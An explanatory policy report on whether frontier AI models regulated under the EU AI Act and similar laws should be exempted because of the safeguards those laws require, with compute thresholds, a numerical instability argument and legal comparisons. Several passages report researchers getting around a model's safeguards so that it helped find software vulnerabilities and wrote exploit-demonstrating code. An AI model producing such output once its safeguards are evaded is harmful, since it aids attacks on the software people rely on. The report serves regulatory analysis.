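# Exempting AI models for adopting the safeguards that regulation requires

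## How AI rules attach duties to a class of models

Several governments treat the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models as a separate class and place special duties on the companies that develop them. Most of these duties require a company to find out what harm its model could do and take measures against it. A company that has taken those measures can reasonably argue that its model has become less dangerous and ask the regulator to remove the model from the class. Whether the regulator can agree, and on what terms, depends on how the law is written.

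Suppose a provider (the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market) trains a large language model with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, and engineers measure training computation by counting them. The law's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the model is in the regulated class. Before release, the provider trains the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons, adds a second program that checks its answers and blocks dangerous ones, and secures the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Hired testers spend a month trying to get past these safeguards and rarely succeed. The provider then writes to the regulator to argue that the model is now safe and so does not belong in a class meant for dangerous models.

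EU law already gives providers an occasion to send such a letter. Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose model meets the legal trigger for the class may submit a rebuttal arguing that the model does not belong there. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules. It considered and rejected rebuttals based on safeguards in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The way these laws work helps explain its position.

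### A test for coverage, and the duties that follow

Most rules for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day, use a test to determine which models they cover, then impose duties on the providers of those models. A model's designation is the legal status that puts it in the covered class, whether that status comes automatically or through a regulator's decision. A duty is anything the law requires of the provider because of that designation.

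*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill, describes the basic task of regulation as deciding which entities must meet which obligations. Regulators usually do this with a threshold, which the report defines as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely. Managing its loans prudently does not exempt a bank from this supervision, which is meant to ensure such prudence.

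AI laws agree more on developers' duties than on which models are covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, international and industry frameworks up to June 2026. All nine have developers write and maintain a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models' risks, and act to reduce them. The tests for coverage vary widely. The EU places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and lets the Commission add smaller ones. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, start at 10^26 FLOP and apply only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three notable models were above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds.

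As of December 2026, the EU has the most demanding of these regimes in operation. It regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and providers' duties include testing models, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting against theft. Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

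The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for "high-risk AI systems", a separate part of the Act that covers uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. This caused some confusion about what is in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

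The United States has no federal statute of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked.

### Why the test counts computation

Some laws use training compute to identify dangerous models, although the computation itself harms no one. The reasons for using it are largely practical, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets them out in full.

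The amount of computation used in training is easy to work out. It depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of training data, and a provider can also calculate it from the hardware used. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 would take around a thousand such chips running at that speed for a year. They estimate that the computation costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Since cost rises with computation, the test mostly spares small companies and universities.

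Providers also know a model's training compute early, because they have to reserve chips and budget for them before a large training run starts. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total beforehand, and they must notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. Those measures come too late to trigger duties that apply earlier, such as protecting the weights from theft during training or keeping certain material out of the training data.

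Outsiders can also, in principle, check how much computing power a company has used, because the firms that rent it out can see each customer's usage. The California working group thought this kind of check was important and pointed to an earlier AI policy in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether the rules covered them, and many concluded that the rules did not.

Training computation is a useful measure only if it is related to danger, and Heim and Koessler connect the two in three steps. Under regularities that researchers call scaling laws, more training computation tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. A model that performs better can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on it. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and the imprecision accumulates,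 so Heim and Koessler call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Training computation has probably become a weaker proxy for capability since Heim and Koessler wrote. They already cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run could add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation, usually at a small fraction of the cost. Ansari adds that models now gain capability from computation at the time of use, for example by reasoning longer or making many attempts at a problem, which a count of training operations does not include. For such reasons Heim and Koessler, like the California working group, would use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Finer tests would then determine which measures each model needs.

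A compute threshold is a crude test and will sometimes include the wrong model. A training run can go badly and leave a provider with an expensive model that does little. It seems right that this provider should be able to leave the class, and the rebuttal exists for such cases. The provider in the opening case wants to use the same rebuttal, but its training run went well and its model can do everything the regulator feared. It argues instead that its safeguards block access to the dangerous capabilities. The count of operations has no bearing on that argument, since training the model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP with or without the safeguards.

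### Capability, safeguards and two kinds of risk

Four terms help to take the provider's letter apart.

Capability is what a model can do when testers draw out its full performance without its safeguards. Casual use tends to understate it. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators give a model further training and other enhancements before they judge what it can do. In the opening case, suppose the testers also receive a version without the refusal training or the screening program. They connect it to ordinary hacking tools, let it try each problem many times, and find that it can break into widely used server software. The model then has that capability, even if the public version refuses to help.

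A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm while leaving the underlying capability in place. The provider has three: the refusal training, the screening program and the protection of the weights. They work in different ways and fail in different ways. A cleverly worded request may get around the refusals, for instance, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the screening program behind. But each of them stands between the capability and a person who would misuse it, and none removes the capability. (Some measures are harder to place, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.)

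Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards. For the provider's model, it is the harm to expect if anyone could download the version that breaks into servers. Greater capability raises this risk, but Heim and Koessler note that risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and have the means, and on how well society can absorb an attack. The same model would carry less inherent risk if system administrators patched their servers promptly.

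Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Here it covers the few requests that the screening program misses, the chance that someone steals the weights, and anything the hired testers failed to think of in their month of testing.

When the provider writes that its model is "safe", it can only mean that residual risk is low. Its evidence is that testers could not get past the safeguards. The regulator can learn from this how well the safeguards held up that month, but almost nothing about inherent risk. If anything, the effort put into the safeguards suggests that the provider thinks the inherent risk is substantial. Yet the class exists because of what its models can do. In the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, legislators asked for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

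### Why the request is tempting, and why it is suspect

The provider still has a decent argument, and it should trouble anyone who cares about actual harm. Suppose its model would cause 100 units of harm a year without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent 95 of them, leaving a residual risk of 5. A competitor's weaker model, just below the threshold, has an inherent risk of 20 and no safeguards, so its residual risk is also 20. The law then places its heaviest duties on the provider's model, which does a quarter as much harm, and leaves the competitor's model alone.

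The California working group's starting point seems to favour the provider. The group says that good regulation is proportionate, so the burden on a company should match the risk. A provider could argue that if the risk has fallen from 100 to 5, its burden should fall too. Heim and Koessler likewise say that companies should be able to drop precautions taken because of a compute threshold if these later turn out to be unnecessary. Their point gives the provider only limited support, because a precaution is unnecessary when the danger it guards against was never there, whereas a filter that stops 95 units of harm a year is necessary.

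Compliance also costs money, since evaluations, security and incident reporting take staff and time, and the duties may reach companies they weren't designed for. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show they meet their duties, assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop distinguishing the most advanced models from others. A company some way behind the leaders, with a well-protected model and a large compliance bill, understandably wants to leave the regulated class. Allowing companies to leave might even be useful if it led them to build better safeguards than they otherwise would.

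The figure of 5 is low because the safeguards are running, and the provider has to keep safeguards running because its model is in the class. If the regulator grants the request, that duty ends. The provider may well keep the screening program out of conscience or to protect its reputation. But screening costs money on every answer and sometimes blocks harmless requests, which annoys paying customers, so the provider will be under pressure to loosen it. It could switch the screening off the week after leaving the class without breaching any duty that the class imposes. The model would be exactly as capable as before, and much of the risk would return.

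## Why an exemption for required safeguards defeats itself

The provider's request runs into this trouble even if its safeguards are excellent. The difficulty arises under one particular kind of rule. The regulator puts a model in the class when its residual risk reaches a threshold, takes it out when residual risk drops below, and gives full credit for safeguards that the provider had to adopt because the model was in the class. Under such a rule, the argument runs as follows:

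1. A model belongs in the regulated class if, and only if, its current residual risk is at or above the threshold.
2. Its provider has a duty to keep the required safeguards only while the model is in the class.
3. A provider that keeps the required safeguards holds residual risk below the threshold.
4. A provider that is free to choose its own safeguards lets residual risk rise to the threshold or beyond.
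5. Therefore, whichever status the model has, the rule calls for the opposite one.

When a model is in the class, its provider must keep the safeguards and does so. Residual risk is then below the threshold, so the model should leave. When a model is outside the class, its provider is free to loosen the safeguards and does so. Residual risk then rises above the threshold again, so the model should return. The premises are consistent with one another, but the rule never settles whether the model belongs in the class. The argument also assumes that the safeguards work, because a model with poor safeguards would stay in the class.

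The best-known legal version of this reasoning is in Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), a case about American voting rights. The Voting Rights Act required certain states and counties with a record of discrimination to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their election rules. According to Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting*, the Justice Department dealt with more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in those places over 22 years. Ginsburg accused the majority of treating the law's success as a reason to stop using it. She compared this to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm "because you are not getting wet".

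The U.S. Supreme Court majority objected to the formula that picked out the covered places, which rested on 40-year-old facts with "no logical relation to the present day". The umbrella comparison holds only where discrimination is still a threat, and the majority doubted that so old a formula could identify those places. Officials and attitudes in a county can change over forty years, and discrimination might then stay low without federal approval. The majority's doubt has less force for an AI model, because a trained model's capabilities do not fade while a filter blocks them.

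The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems offer a closer parallel. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a use the Act lists as high-risk, and promises that a human recruiter will review every ranking. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the company could not take the software out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Classification depends on the system's purpose, which a reviewer doesn't change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the company would be asking for an exemption from the rules because it had followed one of them. Under the draft, human involvement can still count as evidence that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, because it helps show what the system does.

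The Commission's 2025 guidelines lead to the same result for general-purpose models. The same question arises in American air-pollution permitting when a factory stays under an emissions limit only because of its filters.

### A model with three numbers

A small numerical model, original to this report, makes the argument easier to check. Its numbers don't describe any real AI system.

Let A be the risk when the provider is free to choose its safeguards, B the risk when it meets its duty, and T the threshold for designation. All three are amounts of expected harm per year, which reflects both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. T is a risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes from thresholds based on capabilities or training computation. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is based on training computation, so it is not an example of T.

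A is usually lower than inherent risk, because a provider with no legal duty rarely removes every safeguard. For example, suppose a model has an inherent risk of 100. Without a legal duty, its provider might keep the refusal training, which it has already paid for, and switch off most of the screening to save money, which could leave a risk of 40. With all the required safeguards running, the risk is 4. We also assume that required safeguards never make a model more dangerous, so B is never greater than A.

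If A = 40, B = 4 and T = 10, the model scores 4 while it is in the class. That is below 10, so the regulator should release it. After release, the provider cuts back its safeguards and the score returns to 40. The regulator should then designate the model again, which brings the score back to 4, and the provider asks for release again.

Other numbers give other results. A model can stay outside the class only if A is below T, and can stay inside only if B is at or above T. That leaves three cases:

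- **A is below T.** Suppose the provider, left to itself, keeps risk at 8. The model never enters the class, and there is nothing to exempt it from.
- **B is at or above T.** Suppose the required safeguards bring risk down only to 15. The model enters the class and stays there, because its provider never earns the exemption.
- **T lies above B and no higher than A.** The provider earns the exemption, loses it by using it, and earns it again. Neither status is stable.

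The exemption makes a difference only when T lies between B and A, and in that case it has no stable result. Better safeguards also make that case more likely. The exemption gives a provider whose safeguards leave a risk of 15 a reason to improve them until the risk is 9, but then allows the provider to drop them and return to a risk of 40.

The damage depends on how long the model spends outside the class. If it is out for a fraction f of the time, average risk is 4 + 36f. A model that alternates, one year in and one year out, has an average risk of 22, more than twice the threshold of 10. To keep the average below the threshold, the regulator would have to limit the time outside to less than a sixth of the year, or about two months. Leaving the model in the class would keep the risk at 4. These averages understate the harm, because some harms do not reverse when the duty returns. If someone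 steals the weights during a month of loose security, the provider can restore its screening program but cannot recover the stolen copy.

### Instability, freedom and missing evidence

The example combines three problems that people can easily confuse, and each can occur without the others.

The lack of a stable outcome is a fault in the rule itself. It would remain even if the provider were completely honest and the regulator could measure the model's risk accurately at any moment. The measured risk would be 4 and then 40, and the regulator would be right to change the model's status each time.

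A rule that switches on and off can still control a risk, but only if the regulator can react about as fast as the risk changes. A thermostat can control heating this way because a room cools slowly, the sensor reads the temperature continuously, and the boiler responds within minutes. But an AI provider can loosen an output filter in an afternoon, while a regulator needs weeks or months to test a model, hear the provider and issue a decision.

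The provider's freedom to drop its safeguards is a separate problem from the instability, and a stable rule can have it too. A legislator who saw only the instability might make release permanent, so that the regulator could never again designate a model that had once scored below 10. The model would be released with a score of 4, and its score would rise to 40 and stay there once the provider dropped the safeguards. Its status would be stable, but the public would be worse off than under the rule under which it kept switching.

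The loss of evidence would matter even if the provider never changed its safeguards. A regulator learns that the risk is 4 from the evaluations and incident reports that providers of models in the class must produce. Once the model is outside the class, the risk may still be 4, but the regulator's only evidence is an old test result.

Test results about safeguards go out of date quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, and described it as "made safe for general use". Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around the safeguards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the method let the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic added a safeguard against that method, and warned that making any model fully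 robust to such tricks was "probably impossible". The model had not changed between the launch and the Amazon report, but people had learned more about how to get past its protections, so B was higher than it had looked.

In that case outsiders found the weakness, which suggests that a regulator could still learn of some weaknesses without mandatory reports. It could not rely on outsiders, though, since they have no duty to look for weaknesses or report them. EU rules offer some further protection, because a provider whose rebuttal the European Commission has accepted must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. But a provider with no duty to keep testing may not find out that they have changed.

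Evidence is also a problem when deciding which models to regulate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes regulating models that could have dangerous capabilities, but concedes the drawback that someone has to assess how likely a model is to have them before anyone knows whether the rules apply. A test of residual risk also requires an assessment of the safeguards, which has to be repeated whenever the provider changes them or attackers improve.

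Poor evidence may also hide the instability. The rule returns a model to the class at 40 only if someone has measured 40. The model in the example might therefore leave the class once, on the basis of a careful evaluation, and stay out because nobody evaluates it again.

### When the argument fails

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold, and in some circumstances they do not.

If a provider could not undo its safeguards, exempting its model would do no harm, because risk would stay at 4 whatever the provider wanted. Few of today's safeguards are permanent. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which TechSpot describes as versions of the same underlying model. Fable is for general use, with safeguards that block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research. Mythos has fewer such restrictions and is available only to approved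 organisations. A company that offers one model with two sets of safeguards can evidently change them without building a new model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions in that release, about three months after Fable 5 came out. Such adjustments can be improvements, but a provider that can tighten a filter can also loosen it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse, though it may not count as a safeguard.

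The argument also fails if the provider would keep its safeguards anyway, perhaps because its customers or insurers insist on them or its staff would otherwise resign. A would then be close to B, and if A were below T, the model would not have belonged in the class to begin with. But nobody can observe A while the duty is in force, so the regulator has to guess what the provider would do if it could stop running its safeguards. A promise to keep them is weak evidence. Past conduct is better evidence, especially if the provider ran similar safeguards before any law required them, but it is still an imperfect guide because owners, managers and competitors change.

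Commercial pressure is a reason to doubt that providers would keep safeguards that frustrate users if no government were involved. After the Amazon report, Anthropic began redirecting requests blocked by its new safeguard to a different model, Opus 4.8. Thomas and colleagues report that the company acknowledged this would frustrate users. Anthropic did this while the US government was restricting access to its model, so its decision is little evidence of what a provider would accept without government involvement.

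A serious objection to the argument is that fear of returning to the class could have the same effect as good intentions. Suppose the provider knows that the regulator will measure its model's risk every month and designate the model if its risk reaches 10. The provider could hold the risk at 9, stay outside the class indefinitely and avoid all its duties. A is then 9, and the rule is stable. The threshold works somewhat like a speed limit, which drivers obey without being put in a special class of dangerous drivers.

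A risk of 9 is more than double the 4 that the duty achieved, so the public bears more risk in exchange for the provider's freedom. A legislator might accept that. But the threat also works only if the regulator can measure the risk of models outside the class, whose providers no longer have to report to it. If the regulator measures every two years, a provider could run at a risk of 40 most of the time and lower it before each inspection.

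The strength of the argument also depends on how much the duties themselves reduce the risk. Suppose a law only required providers to publish a safety plan and report incidents, and a provider chose its screening program for its own reasons. Exempting its model would end the publishing and reporting but would not affect the screening. A and B would be nearly equal, and credit for the screening would not be circular, because the law never required it.

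Some of the EU's duties reduce risk, while others, such as incident reporting, mainly keep the regulator informed. This slightly weakens the charge of circularity but raises a different objection to the exemption. A provider with a good output filter may not need another filter, but that is no reason to stop reporting serious incidents, because the reports are how anyone would learn that the filter had failed. An exemption from every duty would go well beyond what the provider's evidence supports.

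Finally, the regulator can make the safeguards a condition of the exemption. The model leaves the regulated class, but the provider must keep the screening program, and the model returns to the class if the provider stops. The exemption therefore does not end the duty to keep the safeguards that justified it.

The United States did something close to this in 2026. On 12 June the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic said the order followed the Amazon report. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had put new safeguards in place. In a letter seen by Thomas and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote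 that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

In this case, a government granted relief from export controls on two named models because of the company's safeguards, although such controls differ from a regulated class with a list of duties. The government's letter partly addressed each of the three problems: the relief could last as long as the commitments did, the company could not abandon them without consequence, and it had to keep supplying some information. How well this works depends on whether the government would notice a breach and act on it. A provider that must keep its safeguards, report to the government and expect renewed restrictions if it fails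 is also in effect still regulated, though more lightly.

### The case for counting safeguards

People who would designate models on residual risk have a good reply. Suppose two providers have equally capable models, each with an inherent risk of 100. One spends heavily on safeguards and holds the risk at 4, while the other does the minimum and leaves it at 40. A test that ignores safeguards puts both models in the same class with the same duties, although one is ten times as dangerous. This looks unfair to the careful provider, and it gives the careless one no reason to do more than the duties require.

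*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes the case as a matter of EU law. It argues that a model needs more than high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, to be classified as posing systemic risk. The Act's classification rule appears to cover any model with such capabilities, but the Act separately defines systemic risk in terms of significant harm that can spread at scale. If the capabilities were sufficient, the class would include any of the most advanced models, even one whose "near-perfect guardrails" meant that it posed no systemic risk. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, makes a related complaint about compute thresholds, warning that regulators could direct their scrutiny at models above the line that pose no greater risk than models below it.

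The complaint about unfairness is weaker than it looks, because the same duties burden a careful provider less than a careless one. The careful provider already runs the safeguards that the law requires, and the Commission lets it count them towards its duty to reduce risk. The careless provider has to build them. If safeguards are the expensive part of compliance, designation costs the careless provider far more, even though safeguards play no part in the test for entering the class.

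The careful provider still has to pay for evaluations, documentation and incident reports. It may find these tiresome, but a regulator can use them to tell it apart from its careless rival. The "near-perfect guardrails" example depends on someone knowing that the guardrails are near-perfect. Because the provider can alter them and attackers are always probing them, that knowledge has to come from continued testing, and an exemption would remove the duty to test.

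The reply is partly right. Under a test that ignores safeguards, a provider gains little legal benefit from cutting its risk from 4 to 1, and its reporting costs may not fall with the risk. If the duties are much heavier than a well-protected model warrants, there is a strong case for lightening them. Lawmakers can do this by adjusting what the law requires of models in the class, without exempting them.

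Using residual risk to bring models into the class also has an advantage: it would catch the weaker competitor just below the compute threshold, with a risk of 20 and no safeguards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that less advanced models can do serious and widespread harm, and points to image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures. But to find such models, someone has to test a great many harmless ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the compute test because it confines testing for dangerous capabilities to a handful of large developers that can afford it. Under a test of residual risk, start-ups would have to pay for evaluations too, and many would learn only that the law did not apply to them.

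## How the EU AI Act decides which models present systemic risk

The EU AI Act sorts general-purpose models mainly by capability, so it avoids the cost of testing every start-up's safeguards and most of the instability. The Commission's refusal to accept safeguards as grounds for a rebuttal suits the Act's purpose well but fits its wording less neatly, which would give a provider some basis for contesting the refusal.

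### What counts as systemic risk

Whether a model is classed as presenting systemic risk depends on two definitions in Article 3 of the Act. One of them, Article 3(64), defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This test compares models with each other rather than measuring harm, so the standard rises whenever the most advanced models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out using a fixed level of capability as the standard.

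A model can therefore stop fitting the definition without changing. A model that matches the best in 2026 will no longer do so if competitors are far ahead by 2028. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh criticise this "moving target problem" in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, because the model may be just as dangerous as before. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't make the definition circular, because the model falls behind through its competitors' progress, whatever its own provider does about safeguards.

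Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact ..." of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of businesses that build products on a model and sell them on. The model in the opening case, which can break into widely used server software, seems to meet all three conditions because few models can do this, the harm is easy to foresee, and every product built on the model could pass the ability along.

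The words "specific to" are hard to apply, and Hacker and his co-authors consider three readings. On the narrowest, only the most advanced models can pose that type of risk, so almost nothing qualifies, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On the broadest, the risk need only come from abilities that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text, so far more qualifies. They conclude that a middle reading fits the Act best, although they would prefer a broader law. On that reading, a risk is systemic if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. They cite the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A provider could use the same definition to argue that its safeguards lower the risk, because a good output filter makes harm less probable.

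### Two ways into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the wording in force on 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to be classed as presenting systemic risk. Either suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level.

The Commission can specify the technical tools for the capability test in delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. Without them, classification depends mostly on the presumption in Article 51(2) that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, unless its provider can show otherwise. In a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, the legislators called computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and wanted benchmarks to supplement it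 (European Commission, *Recital 111*).

The count of computation is cumulative and includes the main training run, later fine-tuning meant to improve the model, and the generation of artificial training data. According to a European Commission FAQ, a provider may leave out the computation used to generate artificial data that is publicly accessible. It may also leave out the computation used to train the model that generated the data.

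The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under different names. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would therefore probably count as one model, although their safeguards differ. It would be odd if Fable's filters could take that single model out of the systemic-risk class while approved organisations used Mythos with fewer restrictions. A test based on capability avoids this problem because both versions have the same underlying capability.

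The provider must include its estimate of the training computation, to two significant figures, in the notification due within two weeks, and explain how it calculated the estimate. In the opening case, the provider would report 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose first estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total during and after training, because later development of the same model also counts.

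If a provider does not notify the Commission that its model meets the condition for systemic risk, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider for failing to notify. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out later.

### How a provider can contest the classification

The provider can attach a rebuttal to its notification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its "specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks even though it meets the condition for the class. The guidelines deal separately with two arguments a provider might make.

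The more straightforward argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. This suits a provider whose expensive training run went wrong. The provider should submit whatever it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises it to add other evidence of what the model can do, such as its architecture, the number of its parameters (the values that training adjusts), the tools it is expected to use, and how the provider selected and processed the training data.

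The burden of proof is on the provider. Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not shown that the model is free of systemic risks. The guidelines add that arguments about capability must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which suggests that a close case goes against the provider. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the computation threshold. Other things being equal, the provider of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than the provider of one at 9 × 10^25, because a model trained with much more computation is less likely to be far behind the leading models.

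This division of labour seems fair, since the provider has the model, can run the tests and knows what went into the training data, while the Commission would have to ask for that information.

The other argument is that the model has high-impact capabilities but does not present systemic risks. The provider in the opening case would have to argue this, because its own testers found that the model could break into servers. It would most like to rely on its safeguards, but under paragraph 40 of the European Commission's guidelines, mitigations that a provider has adopted or plans to adopt are "not suitable grounds" for excluding a model from the class. The model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. The safeguards may, however, count towards the provider's duty under Article 55 to mitigate those risks.

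It matters that paragraph 40 covers planned mitigations, because providers often have to notify before they have trained the model, when the refusal training and output filter are still only plans. If plans could support a rebuttal, the Commission would have to decide whether a model was safe based on a description of safeguards that nobody had built or tested. Forecasts of capability are uncertain too, but the provider can at least base them on the size of the training run and on results from smaller models.

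The European Commission must give reasons for its decision either way. Before it rejects a rebuttal, it sends the provider a draft, hears the provider's response and gives it access to the Commission's file. The Commission may also consider evidence that arrives after the notification, and its decision can set conditions for reassessing the model. A provider that could offer only forecasts at the start may therefore be able to rely on later evidence.

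### What happens while the Commission decides

Suppose a model crosses the threshold on 1 March, its provider submits a rebuttal on 10 March, and the Commission decides on 1 June. The provider owes the extra duties from 1 March to 1 June whatever the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision on 1 June. Otherwise they continue.

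The duties continue while the Commission considers a rebuttal, because meeting the capability condition triggers them. The Commission's decision then confirms or ends the classification. The rule also makes good practical sense. If a rebuttal suspended the duties, any provider could avoid them for a few months by filing a weak one, and those months might include the end of training and the release. But a provider whose model plainly falls short must still comply for a while with duties it should never have had. That burden is harder to justify, since it falls on exactly the companies the rebuttal is meant to help.

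After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, if it learns that they will, or if the decision turns out to have relied on information that was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision and put the model back in the class. It can also designate the model later through a separate individual decision.

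These conditions work fairly well when the accepted argument was about capability. A weak model rarely becomes a strong one by accident, because its provider would normally have to train it further or give it better tools, and would know that it had done so. If the Commission accepted arguments about safeguards on the same terms, the provider would have to decide after every adjustment to a filter whether the change was substantial. An outsider could also change the facts, as the Amazon researchers did when they found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

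### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk even if its training computation was below 10^25 FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. It must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. None of the criteria mentions safeguards. The right-hand column below gives the likely effect of adding safeguards to a model.

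| Annex XIII criterion | Would safeguards change it? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | No |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | No, unless the provider removes dangerous material from the data |
| (c) Computation used for training | Not noticeably |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | No, unless the provider disables one |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools | Possibly, if testers leave the safeguards on or the provider withdraws tools |
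| (f) Reach, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Only if the provider restricts access |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Only if the provider restricts access |

A provider could exploit a gap in criterion (e). A model trained to refuse hacking tasks may do badly on a hacking benchmark even though it is able to do them, and Annex XIII does not specify whether testers should first get past the refusals. If they don't, the classification would treat the effect of a safeguard as a lack of ability.

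The last two criteria come closer to giving credit for a precaution, because a provider can limit harm by limiting who may use its model. Suppose a model has 12,000 registered business users in the EU, and its provider cuts the number to 9,000 by admitting only companies it has checked. The presumption of high impact would no longer apply, but the same would be true if 3,000 customers had left. The criteria depend on the number of users, whether or not the provider has checked them. Restricting access also does not change the status of a model that is already in the class because of its capabilities.

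The emphasis on reach also brings in dangers that have little to do with how advanced a model is. A mediocre model that thousands of companies rely on could do widespread damage if it failed. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) is a study of reach written for the Commission's research service, though it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

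Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend Annex XIII by delegated act, but only by "specifying and updating" the criteria already there. The Commission could probably use this power to settle how testers should treat refusals under criterion (e). Adding a criterion that counts safeguards in a model's favour would go further, and an opponent could argue that only the legislators may do that.

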